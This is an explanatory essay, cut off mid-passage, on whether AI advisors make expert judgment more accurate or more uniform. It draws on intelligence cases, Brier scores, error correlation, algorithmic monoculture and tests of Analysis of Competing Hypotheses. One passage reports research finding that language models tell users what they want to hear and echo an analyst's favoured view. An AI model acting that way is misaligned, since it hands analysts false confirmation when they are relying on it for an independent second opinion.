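# Do AI advisors improve expert analytic judgment or make it more uniform?

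## What experts judge, what AI advisors add and how both are scored

Analytic judgment means drawing a conclusion from evidence that does not settle the question. Intelligence analysts do this when they estimate whether a government will go to war, physicians when they diagnose a disease from symptoms and scans, and financial analysts when they predict next year's earnings. Many of these experts now consult an AI advisor, a system that gives a recommendation, estimate or argument to the person who makes the final judgment. Most of the newer advisors are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose.

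AI advice might make an expert more accurate. It might also make experts' judgments more alike, so that colleagues who used to catch one another's mistakes start making the same ones. Advice can therefore make every member of a group more accurate and still make the group's combined judgment worse.

### A case: the compound at Abbottabad

In spring 2011 American officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, as he in fact was. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) recount the debate in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. Several pieces of information pointed to bin Laden, but much of the evidence also fitted another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse. The leader of the CIA team on the case put the chance that it was bin Laden at 95 percent. A senior colleague said 60, most people seemed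 to be at about 80, and some went as low as 40 or even 30. President Obama complained that the discussion left him more confused, not more certain, and settled on roughly fifty-fifty. He later called it "a 55-45 situation", as quoted in KUNC's public radio broadcast *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014).

Each of these numbers is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because the events of 2011 happened only once. Friedman and Zeckhauser show how to measure such a belief with bets. An analyst chooses between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if bin Laden is in the compound, and the second wins if a marble drawn blind from an urn of 30 red and 70 black marbles is red. An analyst who prefers the first bet must think there is at least a 30 percent chance that bin Laden is there. The mix of marbles is then changed until the analyst has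 no preference, and the share of red marbles at that point is the analyst's probability.

American agencies usually put such beliefs into words. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that governs analysis across those agencies, ties the words to seven bands of probability. A 60 percent chance is "likely" and a 50 percent chance is "roughly even chance". The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternative hypotheses, in this case the drug dealer and the recluse.

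### Where an AI advisor comes in

*AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service that can see what they cannot. An analyst who consults an AI advisor delegates part of that work again, and that part can come from any stage of the analysis.

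The earliest stage is finding evidence. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to help its analysts search very large stores of data. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's cybersecurity chief as saying that the tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks. But a summary of evidence can contain a judgment. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) gives the example of a surveillance team that watches a suspected spy run stop lights, drive the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. If an AI tool reports only that the suspect drove "evasively", it has already interpreted the evidence, and an analyst cannot tell from the summary that the driver might just have been lost.

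The tool may also make things up, which researchers call hallucination. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies of AI in work with public sources and cyber threats. More than twenty named hallucination as a concern. Only one measured its end-to-end rate in a working system for public sources. The rate was 4 percent, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce.

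An AI advisor can also propose hypotheses. If one had read the Abbottabad file, it could have listed possible occupants whom nobody had thought of. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) cites a study in which AI assistants proposed several accounts of how a crime might have happened. The investigators found some of them new and worth exploring, even if ultimately incorrect, but still had to test them themselves. *Before the Action* (2026) measured how well 15 models propose hypotheses in 988 cases. Each model did so both directly and after choosing from a library of 12 structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step procedures that agencies prescribe to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. The study scored the hypotheses but did not test whether reading them improves an analyst's judgment.

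An advisor can also give its own estimate, such as a 75 percent chance that bin Laden is in the compound. It then acts as one more judge, but every analyst in the building may be consulting it at the same time.

Last, an advisor can criticise a draft by pointing out a missing alternative or a conclusion stronger than its evidence. But language models tend to tell users what they want to hear. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) documents this tendency in the analysis as well as the final answer, and reports that more capable models are more susceptible to it. If an analyst who already favours the bin Laden hypothesis asks such a model to check the reasoning, the model may repeat that view, and its agreement may look like a second opinion.

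### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is how close a judgment comes to the truth. Bin Laden was in the compound, so the true answer was 100 percent. The official who said 60 percent missed by 40 points, and the most doubtful official, who said 30, missed by 70. Some questions, such as why a foreign leader changed course, never get an answer. For these, researchers measure how close a judgment comes to a stated benchmark, such as the probability that follows mathematically from the evidence they supplied.

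Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an analyst says "80 percent" about ten events and eight of them occur, the analyst is well calibrated at that level. If only five occur, the analyst is overconfident. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so we cannot tell from the Abbottabad case alone whether the 95 percent estimate was well judged or lucky.

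The Brier score combines both qualities into one number. For a single forecast it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. At Abbottabad, the 95 percent estimate scores 0.0025, the 80 percent estimate 0.04, the 60 percent estimate 0.16 and the 30 percent estimate 0.49. The president's fifty-fifty scores 0.25 whoever lived there. If the occupant had been a drug dealer, the team leader's 95 percent would have scored 0.9025 and the doubter's 30 percent only 0.09.

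Averaged over many forecasts, the Brier score equals V − D + C. V is the uncertainty of the questions, f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened. D, discrimination, measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. C is the calibration error, the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened.

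Suppose a forecaster is asked about twenty events, of which ten happen, so V is 0.25. The forecaster can sort them into ten likelier events, of which eight happen, and ten less likely ones, of which two happen.

| Forecaster | Says about the likelier ten | Says about the other ten | D | C | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 |
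| Underconfident | 65% | 35% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 |
| Always fifty-fifty | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Calibration alone is a poor goal, since the last forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless. The two in the middle know as much as the first and score worse only because they express that knowledge poorly.

Two studies found that strategic intelligence analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The mean Brier score was 0.074, better than the 0.240 that someone would have scored by always giving the overall frequency of such events. The forecasts fell on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*,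 again found very good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had put into words such as "likely".

An AI advisor therefore has to improve on forecasts that are already good, at least with analysts like these. Their main fault, underconfidence, can also be reduced without AI. In the 2014 study, Mandel and Barnes used a one-line formula to push every forecast toward 0 or 100 percent, turning 75 percent into about 92. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. They tuned the formula on the same forecasts they corrected, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. The formula is still a simple alternative to an AI advisor meant to improve calibration.

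### Anchoring, automation bias and homogenization

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on later judgments. For example, an analyst who would have estimated 40 percent from the file alone might see the AI advisor's estimate of 80 percent first and settle on 65 percent.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's recommendation despite contrary information that the person has or could get. For example, the analyst adopts the machine's estimate of 80 percent even though a report on their desk places bin Laden in another city.

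Homogenization occurs when a shared influence makes people's judgments less diverse. For example, analysts whose estimates would have ranged from 30 to 95 percent might all consult the same advisor and give estimates between 75 and 85 percent.

### Agreeing on the truth and agreeing on a mistake

Homogenization does harm when people converge on an error, because no colleague is left to correct it. If the analysts who converged on 80 percent did so because the advisor had found a decisive document, they lost nothing by agreeing.

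An AI advisor can make each analyst more accurate while making their majority vote less accurate. Suppose three analysts each judge the same ten yes-or-no cases. Working alone, the first errs on cases 1 and 2, the second on cases 3 and 4, and the third on cases 5 and 6. Each is right 80 percent of the time, but the majority is right on all ten cases because the other two outvote whoever is wrong. Now all three use the same advisor, which corrects all those mistakes but misleads everyone on case 7. Each analyst is now right 90 percent of the time, and the majority's accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent. A study that scored only individual analysts would report an improvement. If the advisor had also been right on case 7, the analysts would agree just as often, and the majority would still be right on all ten cases.

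The amount of agreement among experts therefore doesn't show whether AI advice improved their judgment. One also has to know their error correlation, which is how much experts who take advice err on the same cases and in the same direction. Decision makers can't easily tell whether agreement comes from independent judgments or shared advice either. Obama disliked hearing estimates from 30 to 95 percent, but he could at least see from the range that people who had studied the evidence read it differently. If they had all relied on the same advisor, he might have heard 75 to 85 percent and mistaken the agreement for independent confirmation.

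### Why the comparison needs three parties

Evaluating an AI advisor requires scoring the AI alone, as well as experts with and without it. Suppose experts alone have a Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better) and experts with the AI score 0.16, so the advisor helped. If the AI alone scores 0.12, the experts got only half the improvement they would have gotten by adopting its answers unchanged, because they overruled or watered down its advice. If the AI alone scores 0.18, the experts and the AI did better together than either did separately, so the experts contributed something the AI lacked.

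Mandel and Barnes cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, in which the best human forecasters trailed far behind the better statistical models.

How well an AI performs alone depends heavily on the task. In their survey, Palmieri and colleagues contrast two cyber security tests. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91.25 percent, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24 percent. The other test was built from analysts' real work, and models had to sort raw reports, search further and write up a threat. None reached a standard that analysts would accept on the hardest parts. Scores have surely changed with newer models, but a multiple-choice test can still overstate how well an AI would do an analyst's work. The survey also found that evaluation with human analysts is largely absent from this literature.

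### The CIA's "coworkers" and Pfaff's warning

The CIA is adopting AI advisors without waiting for the results. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), deputy director Michael Ellis announced on 9 April 2026 that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and flag trends for human analysts to review. Ellis said officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), Ellis expects the coworkers to be on all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

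Ellis promised that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", which is hard to reconcile with the first item on the list. Key judgments are the conclusions at the head of an intelligence report, so an analyst who starts from a machine's draft of them starts from an answer, the situation where anchoring arises. In the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), John Ratcliffe says that the agency will "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and that only people can decide which path to follow. He mentions no measure of whether analysts' judgments are getting better or worse, which the agency would need to correct course.

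Two months after Ellis spoke, the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published a warning by Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University. Pfaff argues that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it helps form analysts' thoughts, starting with how they frame the problem. Its prose sounds authoritative, so analysts may give it too much weight, and under time pressure they may accept it uncritically. Junior analysts may lose the back-and-forth with mentors that teaches judgment. Pfaff also warns that AI may push analysts toward mainstream interpretations, against a professional tradition that values dissent.

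The article is a theoretical argument that draws on the idea that thinking is spread across people, tools and surroundings. It reports no experiment and gives no figures on what analysts with AI actually do. (Pfaff also holds that AI cannot think, but the warning does not depend on that claim.) Nudging analysts toward mainstream interpretations can also help them, because the mainstream is sometimes right. In 2011 the common view was that there was about an 80 percent chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. He was there, so an advisor that nudged doubters toward that view would have improved their scores. Nudging doubters toward the American agencies' 2002 joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes would have done damage. That estimate was so faulty, as McMahon recounts, that Congress passed the law behind today's analytic standards.

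Others who write for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence have different concerns. Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the agency, fears in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without radical change the intelligence agencies may become obsolete before they realize it. Edmondson, a senior naval intelligence analyst, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms that reward speed gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain.

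Pfaff makes five recommendations. Analysts should mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used. Agencies should enforce dissent, devil's advocacy and structured analytic techniques. They should combine several AI models with human judgment, so that the tools do not all push toward the same answer. They should audit cases in which AI contributed to a mistake and train analysts to question AI output. Marking and auditing would at least leave a record to learn from. The other proposals rest on claims that need testing. For example, using several models protects analysts only if the models make mistakes on different cases.

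## Why shared errors matter: the theory

Combining several judgments, human or machine, helps only if their errors partly cancel. When the judgments are numbers and are averaged, an exact rule determines how much the errors cancel.

### The group's error and the spread of estimates

Suppose three analysts estimate how many missile launchers a country has, and the true number is 20. They say 14, 22 and 30. Their average is 22, which misses by 2, a squared error of 4. Their individual squared errors are 36, 4 and 100, which average 46.7. The difference, 42.7, is the variance of the three estimates, meaning their average squared distance from 22.

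The same holds for any set of estimates. Call the truth θ, an analyst's estimate s and the group's average c. The analyst's error, s − θ, is the sum of two gaps, (s − c) and (c − θ). Squaring the sum gives (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)². Now average this over all the analysts. The middle term drops out, because distances from an average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

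Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. In *Leveraging Diversity*, he illustrates it with the statistician Francis Galton's records of a crowd guessing the weight of a steer. The average individual squared error was 2,956.0, the variance of the guesses was 2,955.4, and the crowd's squared error was the difference, 0.6.

The table shows what different kinds of advice could do to the three analysts, with the truth still at 20.

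| Estimates | Average individual error | Variance | Group's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 22, 30 (no advice) | 46.7 | 42.7 | 4 |
| 23, 24, 25 (advice that is a little high) | 16.7 | 0.7 | 16 |
| 19, 20, 21 (advice that is right) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 10, 22, 34 (more spread, no better informed) | 100 | 96 | 4 |

Advice that is slightly too high cuts the average individual error by almost two thirds but quadruples the group's error. If the advice is correct, the analysts agree just as closely and the group's error falls to zero.

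In the last row, spreading the estimates further apart raised the average individual error by as much as the variance, so the group error did not change. The minus sign therefore does not mean that more diversity always reduces the group error. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) makes the general point that the three quantities cannot vary independently, so the identity cannot show that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate. Douven cites forecasting data in which a wider spread went with a larger group error.

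The identity also applies to probabilities, because the Brier score is a squared error. Four of the Abbottabad estimates, 95, 80, 60 and 30 percent, have an average Brier score of 0.173. Their average, 66 percent, scores 0.114, and the difference of 0.059 is the variance of the estimates. The exact identity fails for other measures of error, but a weaker result holds. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a post on a philosophy blog, the average answer has a smaller error than the expected error of a randomly picked answer under any strictly convex measure, roughly one in which doubling a miss more than doubles the penalty.

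### Error correlation

The identity describes a single question after the answer is known. Predicting how a group will do over many questions requires the error correlation, r, which is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together.

Suppose N judges have no systematic bias, each judge's errors have variance s², and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors has N terms of s², one per judge, and N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

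s² [ r + (1 − r)/N ]

Adding judges shrinks only the (1 − r)/N part. The group's error can never fall below rs², however many people join.

If ten analysts have s² = 100 and r = 0.2, their average has an error variance of 100 × (0.2 + 0.08) = 28. If an AI advisor cuts each analyst's error variance to 64 but raises the correlation to 0.7, the error variance of the average becomes 64 × (0.7 + 0.03) = 46.7. The group's error variance rises by two thirds even though each analyst's falls by 36%. Three analysts without the advisor would do about as well as these ten with it. The advice would help the group only if r stayed below 0.375, where 64 × [r + (1 − r)/10] equals 28.

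A starting value of 0.2 is realistic. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and measured 0.77 among three AI models. The jump to 0.7 among advised analysts is an assumption for the example.

Sharing an advisor raises r even when the advice is good and everyone uses it sensibly. Suppose the advisor is exactly as accurate as one analyst (error variance 100) and its errors are unrelated to the analysts' errors. Each analyst gets the best score by averaging their own estimate with the advisor's, which halves their error variance to 50. If all ten do this, r rises to 0.6. The group's average also moves halfway to the advisor, and its error variance rises from 28 to (28 + 100)/4 = 32. The group's error variance would be lowest, at 21.9, if each analyst moved only 22 percent of the way to the advisor. So the weight that is best for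 an analyst's own accuracy is more than twice the weight that is best for the group.

These results assume that everyone is equally accurate and that nobody shares a bias. If accuracy varies, a simple average is no longer the best way to pool estimates, and a group may do better by giving its most accurate members more weight. A shared bias does more damage. Page's version of the formula adds the square of the bias, which doesn't shrink as the number of judges grows. Suppose the advisor in the first example also makes everyone overestimate by 5, which adds 25 to the expected squared errors with the advisor. Each analyst's error is then 89, still better than 100 without the advisor, but the group's is 71.7, compared with 28 without it.

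Shared errors also weaken majority votes on yes-or-no questions. The Condorcet jury theorem holds that if judges are each right more often than not, and err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Five independent judges who are each right 80 percent of the time produce a majority that is right 94 percent of the time. If all five copied an advisor that is right 90 percent of the time, each judge would be more accurate, but the majority would be right only 90 percent of the time.

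### People who see one another's estimates

Psychologists and physicists studied how shared influence affects crowds before AI advisors became a concern. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, run in sessions of twelve. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006, and estimated each answer five times in a row. Students learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average after each round on two, and saw everyone's estimates on the other two. They were paid for accurate answers in every round, so they gained nothing by conforming for its own sake.

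Seeing other people's answers sharply reduced the variance of the estimates but did not significantly change the group's error. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers, so the range would have misled an outsider about where the truth lay. The students also grew more confident.

Page's identity implies that if the variance falls and the group's error doesn't change, the average individual error must fall by the same amount as the variance. The typical student therefore ended up closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues found that the group became more confident but not collectively more accurate, which is less alarming than their title suggests.

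Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment with American undergraduates, who could also discuss their reasons in a 90-second online chat. People's second estimates were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of 16 questions, and estimates converged on nearly all of them. People who answered twice on their own did not improve on any question. Gürçay and colleagues concluded that sharing information was worth more than staying independent. But those comparisons measure individual accuracy, which seems to have improved in Zurich too. The reasons people shared in the chat can also pass on knowledge that a bare number can't.

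Whether a group gains from social influence also depends on where it starts. In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) modelled the Zurich experiment by assuming that people drift toward the group's average while holding on to their first opinion. A few enormous guesses can pull an arithmetic average far above the typical guess. In Zurich, the average first guess at Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the typical guess (a geometric mean) was 132 and the true figure was 184. Drifting toward such an average raises most guesses, which helps a group that starts too low and harms one that starts too high.

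Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence also depends on how centralised it is. A single AI advisor that everybody consults is close to the most centralised influence possible.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Shared errors can also do harm when no one averages judgments. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves with a simple model that firms competing for the same few candidates can all lose by sharing a good algorithm. The word monoculture comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy a region that grows only one crop, but the losses in the model occur without any such disaster.

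Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, the same to both firms, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

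When a firm hires after a rival that used the algorithm, the algorithm's top candidate is already gone. If the second firm also uses the algorithm, it must take the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluator, that evaluator may prefer a different candidate, who is still available. A ranking's first choice is usually better than its second, so if the two rankings were equally accurate, the second firm would do better with the independent one.

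As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. A firm using its own evaluator would do better if its rival also used an evaluator, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best person behind. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm then becomes slightly more accurate, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than before it existed.

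A numerical example with Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking model illustrates the trap. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The human evaluators rank the best one first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 1.241 | 1.228 |
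| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.279 | 1.237 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 1.237 each, less than the 1.241 each would get if neither did. Their combined payoff would be highest if only one used the algorithm.

The loss here is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61 percent of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one with three candidates the firms lose about 4 percent, and in one with three firms each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates it was better than using separate evaluators. Still, a firm could hardly notice the harm, because the algorithm would be more accurate than the firm's own evaluator whenever it compared the two.

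*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; this is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 model) proves a limit on the loss with any number of firms and sources of advice. When each firm chooses its advice selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best assignment of advice would give. This guarantee still allows a large loss, and it requires that a ranking be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A common bias is again dangerous, because the loss can be unlimited if a source is systematically wrong about some pairs.

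Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that models like the 2021 one assume errors would be independent without a shared algorithm. But human recruiters share prejudices, for instance in favour of attractive candidates, and separate algorithms learn from overlapping data, so a shared algorithm removes less independence than those models assume. They also show that a shared system can beat separate ones if it pools them. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms did best when they all used the average of many separate estimates, slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all used the same single estimate. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that pooling requires someone to keep paying for the separate estimates.

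The hiring model fits some expert work better than the averaging formula does. Intelligence teams choosing which leads to pursue and fund managers looking for underpriced shares gain from looking where others don't. The averaging formula is the right one for analysts who all estimate the same quantity, because they aren't competing for anything.

### When every system fails the same person

Shared errors can harm the people being judged as well as those making the decisions. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they meet, such as when every company's screening software rejects the same applicant. This is a practical concern because one vendor of hiring software, HireVue, claimed 700 client companies.

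They measure it by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three hospitals each miss 10 percent of cases of a disease. If their misses were independent, all three would miss one patient in a thousand. If 2 percent of patients are missed by all three, the ratio is 20. If all three use the same software and follow it, they all miss the same 10 percent, and the ratio is 100. Each hospital still misses 10 percent in every case, so no hospital could detect the problem from its own records.

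Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made the systems' outcomes more alike on three datasets. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the model was adapted.

Hedden and Raghavan object that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm excludes as many people as separate algorithms would, though not the same people. That is a good objection for hiring, but it fails for medicine, where no quota limits how many patients can get a correct diagnosis. A second opinion has a real chance of correcting a misdiagnosis if the second doctor errs independently, but it adds very little if both doctors defer to the same AI advisor.

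### When a shared advisor is the better choice

The same formulas identify situations in which experts should share an advisor without worrying much about correlation.

A group can benefit from a shared advisor despite the shared errors, most clearly when the advisor is much more accurate than the experts. The advisor's accuracy should be compared with that of the group's combined judgment. In the earlier example, each of the ten analysts has an error variance of 100, but their average has an error variance of 28. If they all adopted the answers of an advisor with an error variance of 50, each analyst's error variance would halve, but the group's would rise from 28 to 50. With an advisor whose error variance is 20, the group would improve even if everyone copied its answers.

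Correlation also doesn't matter when one person decides alone. With N = 1, r drops out of the formula, leaving s². A doctor working alone on a night shift should want the advice that most improves their own judgment, even if every other doctor is getting the same advice.

The third situation is a group that never pools its judgments, such as ten analysts who each cover a different country. Only their individual accuracy counts, so the drop from 100 to 64 is entirely a gain on average. But shared errors can still make failures happen together. Ten independent analysts will usually have a few mistakes among them at any time, whereas ten who rely on one advisor may all miss the same kind of deception in the same week. That matters if a government can cope with one surprise but not with several at once.

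Sharing can also slow learning, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated 1,000 people choosing one after another between two options, each picking whichever had the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, an unlucky start could turn people away from the better option permanently. Groups that kept separate records were more likely, together, to gather enough evidence to identify it. Similarly, in intelligence work, if every analyst's advisor ranks a hypothesis low, nobody collects the evidence that could raise it.

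## Experiments on structured analytic techniques

Intelligence agencies have taught their analysts structured analytic techniques for two decades. Training every analyst in one procedure carries much the same risk as giving them all the same AI advisor. Researchers have run about a dozen experiments on these techniques, mostly after agencies had adopted them, and have usually found little or no benefit.

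### Adopted first, tested later

For years, structured techniques were optional tools that Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, and a few colleagues recommended to analysts. That changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which reviewers blamed partly on intelligence failures. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, which became a standard part of analysts' training. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

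Some techniques are simple. In a key assumptions check, analysts list what they are taking for granted and question each item. In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups argue for rival conclusions. Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is more elaborate. The analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

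Heuer called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in a chapter of the same name. Jeffrey Cooper also recommended ACH in a paper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that people downloaded tens of thousands of copies of that paper, which the CIA had kept off its website. The US government's 2009 handbook on structured techniques describes ACH as highly effective for large amounts of data but cites no evidence.

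*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 review by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the policy research institute RAND, found that no agency it examined routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. Heuer himself had pointed out in 2009 that nobody in the agencies had the authority or resources to test them.

The RAND team also read 63 finished intelligence reports. Eighteen visibly used a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. Those reports considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. The team did not check whether the reports turned out to be right. Analysts may also have chosen scenarios for questions that were already open-ended, so the techniques may not have caused the difference. None of the eighteen visibly used ACH, the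 technique researchers have tested most.

### The eight steps of ACH

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) lists eight steps. An analyst could have applied them to the compound at Abbottabad as follows.

1. List all the possible hypotheses, so that only one can be true: bin Laden lives there, or another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.
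2. List the relevant evidence, including things one would expect to see but doesn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Go along each row and rate how well that item fits each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the hypotheses.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is tentatively the most likely.
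6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong.
7. Report the conclusion and say why the other hypotheses are less likely.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Here is a small matrix with two of the hypotheses. The evidence and the ratings are made up for illustration.

| Evidence | Bin Laden | Drug dealer |
|---|---|---|
| A former courier of bin Laden's lives there | 2 | 0 |
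| A man walks in the courtyard but never goes out | 2 | 0 |
| The residents burn their rubbish | 2 | 1 |
| The family is the same size as bin Laden's | 2 | 0 |
| Nobody has seen any armed guards | −2 | −1 |
| **ACH score (negative ratings only)** | **−2** | **−1** |
| Sum of all ratings | 6 | 0 |

Four of the five items strongly support the bin Laden hypothesis, and only one faintly supports the drug dealer. But step 5 counts only the last row, so the drug dealer ranks higher. The current version of ACH also adjusts negative ratings for the credibility of the evidence, but that doesn't change the ranking here. If the report about the guards has low credibility, the scores become −1.4 for bin Laden and −0.7 for the drug dealer. If the analyst reaches step 6 and supposes that the guards are simply out of sight, the two hypotheses tie at zero despite the other four items.

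Probability theory gives a very different answer. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Each of the four supporting facts is three times as likely if bin Laden lives there as if a drug dealer does, and the absence of guards is only a third as likely. If the facts are independent, the odds in favour of bin Laden are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of 96 percent.

Heuer deliberately left out supporting evidence because he worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for a view one already holds. He also drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes and no number of white swans can prove. "Bin Laden lives in this house" is a claim about a single case, which a clear photograph of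 his face could confirm but few single facts could rule out.

The ratings also depend on how readily an analyst uses the extreme scores. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. They all rate the five items −1, so A scores −5. Ana rates each of the three items against B −2, so B scores −6. Ben gives −2 twice and −1 once, so B scores −5. Carla saves −2 for evidence that would be nearly impossible if the hypothesis were true, so she gives −1 three times and B scores −3. They read the evidence the same way, but Ana concludes that A is more likely, Ben that the two are tied, and Carla that B is more likely.

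### A trial with fifty British analysts

The most thorough test of ACH involved fifty analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers included David Mandel, who had also scored the 1,514 strategic forecasts. They randomly assigned half the analysts to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on a test case. The other half worked on the same case however they liked and took the course afterwards.

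The case concerned a man captured in the fictional region of Zuma, where everyone belongs to one of four tribes. The analysts read each tribe's share of the population: Acanda 5 percent, Bango 20, Conda 30 and Dengo 45. They also learned how common twelve characteristics are in each tribe. For example, 90 percent of the Conda are under 40, but only 10 percent of the Acanda are. The captive had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could trust his answers about himself. He said, for instance, that he was under 40 and did not practise a religion.

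To find the correct answer in a case like this, one multiplies each tribe's share of the population by the probability of each of the twelve answers in that tribe, then scales the four results to add up to 100 percent. This assumes that the characteristics are independent within each tribe. The probability that the man is Conda is 46 percent, Dengo 31 percent, Bango 15 percent and Acanda 8 percent.

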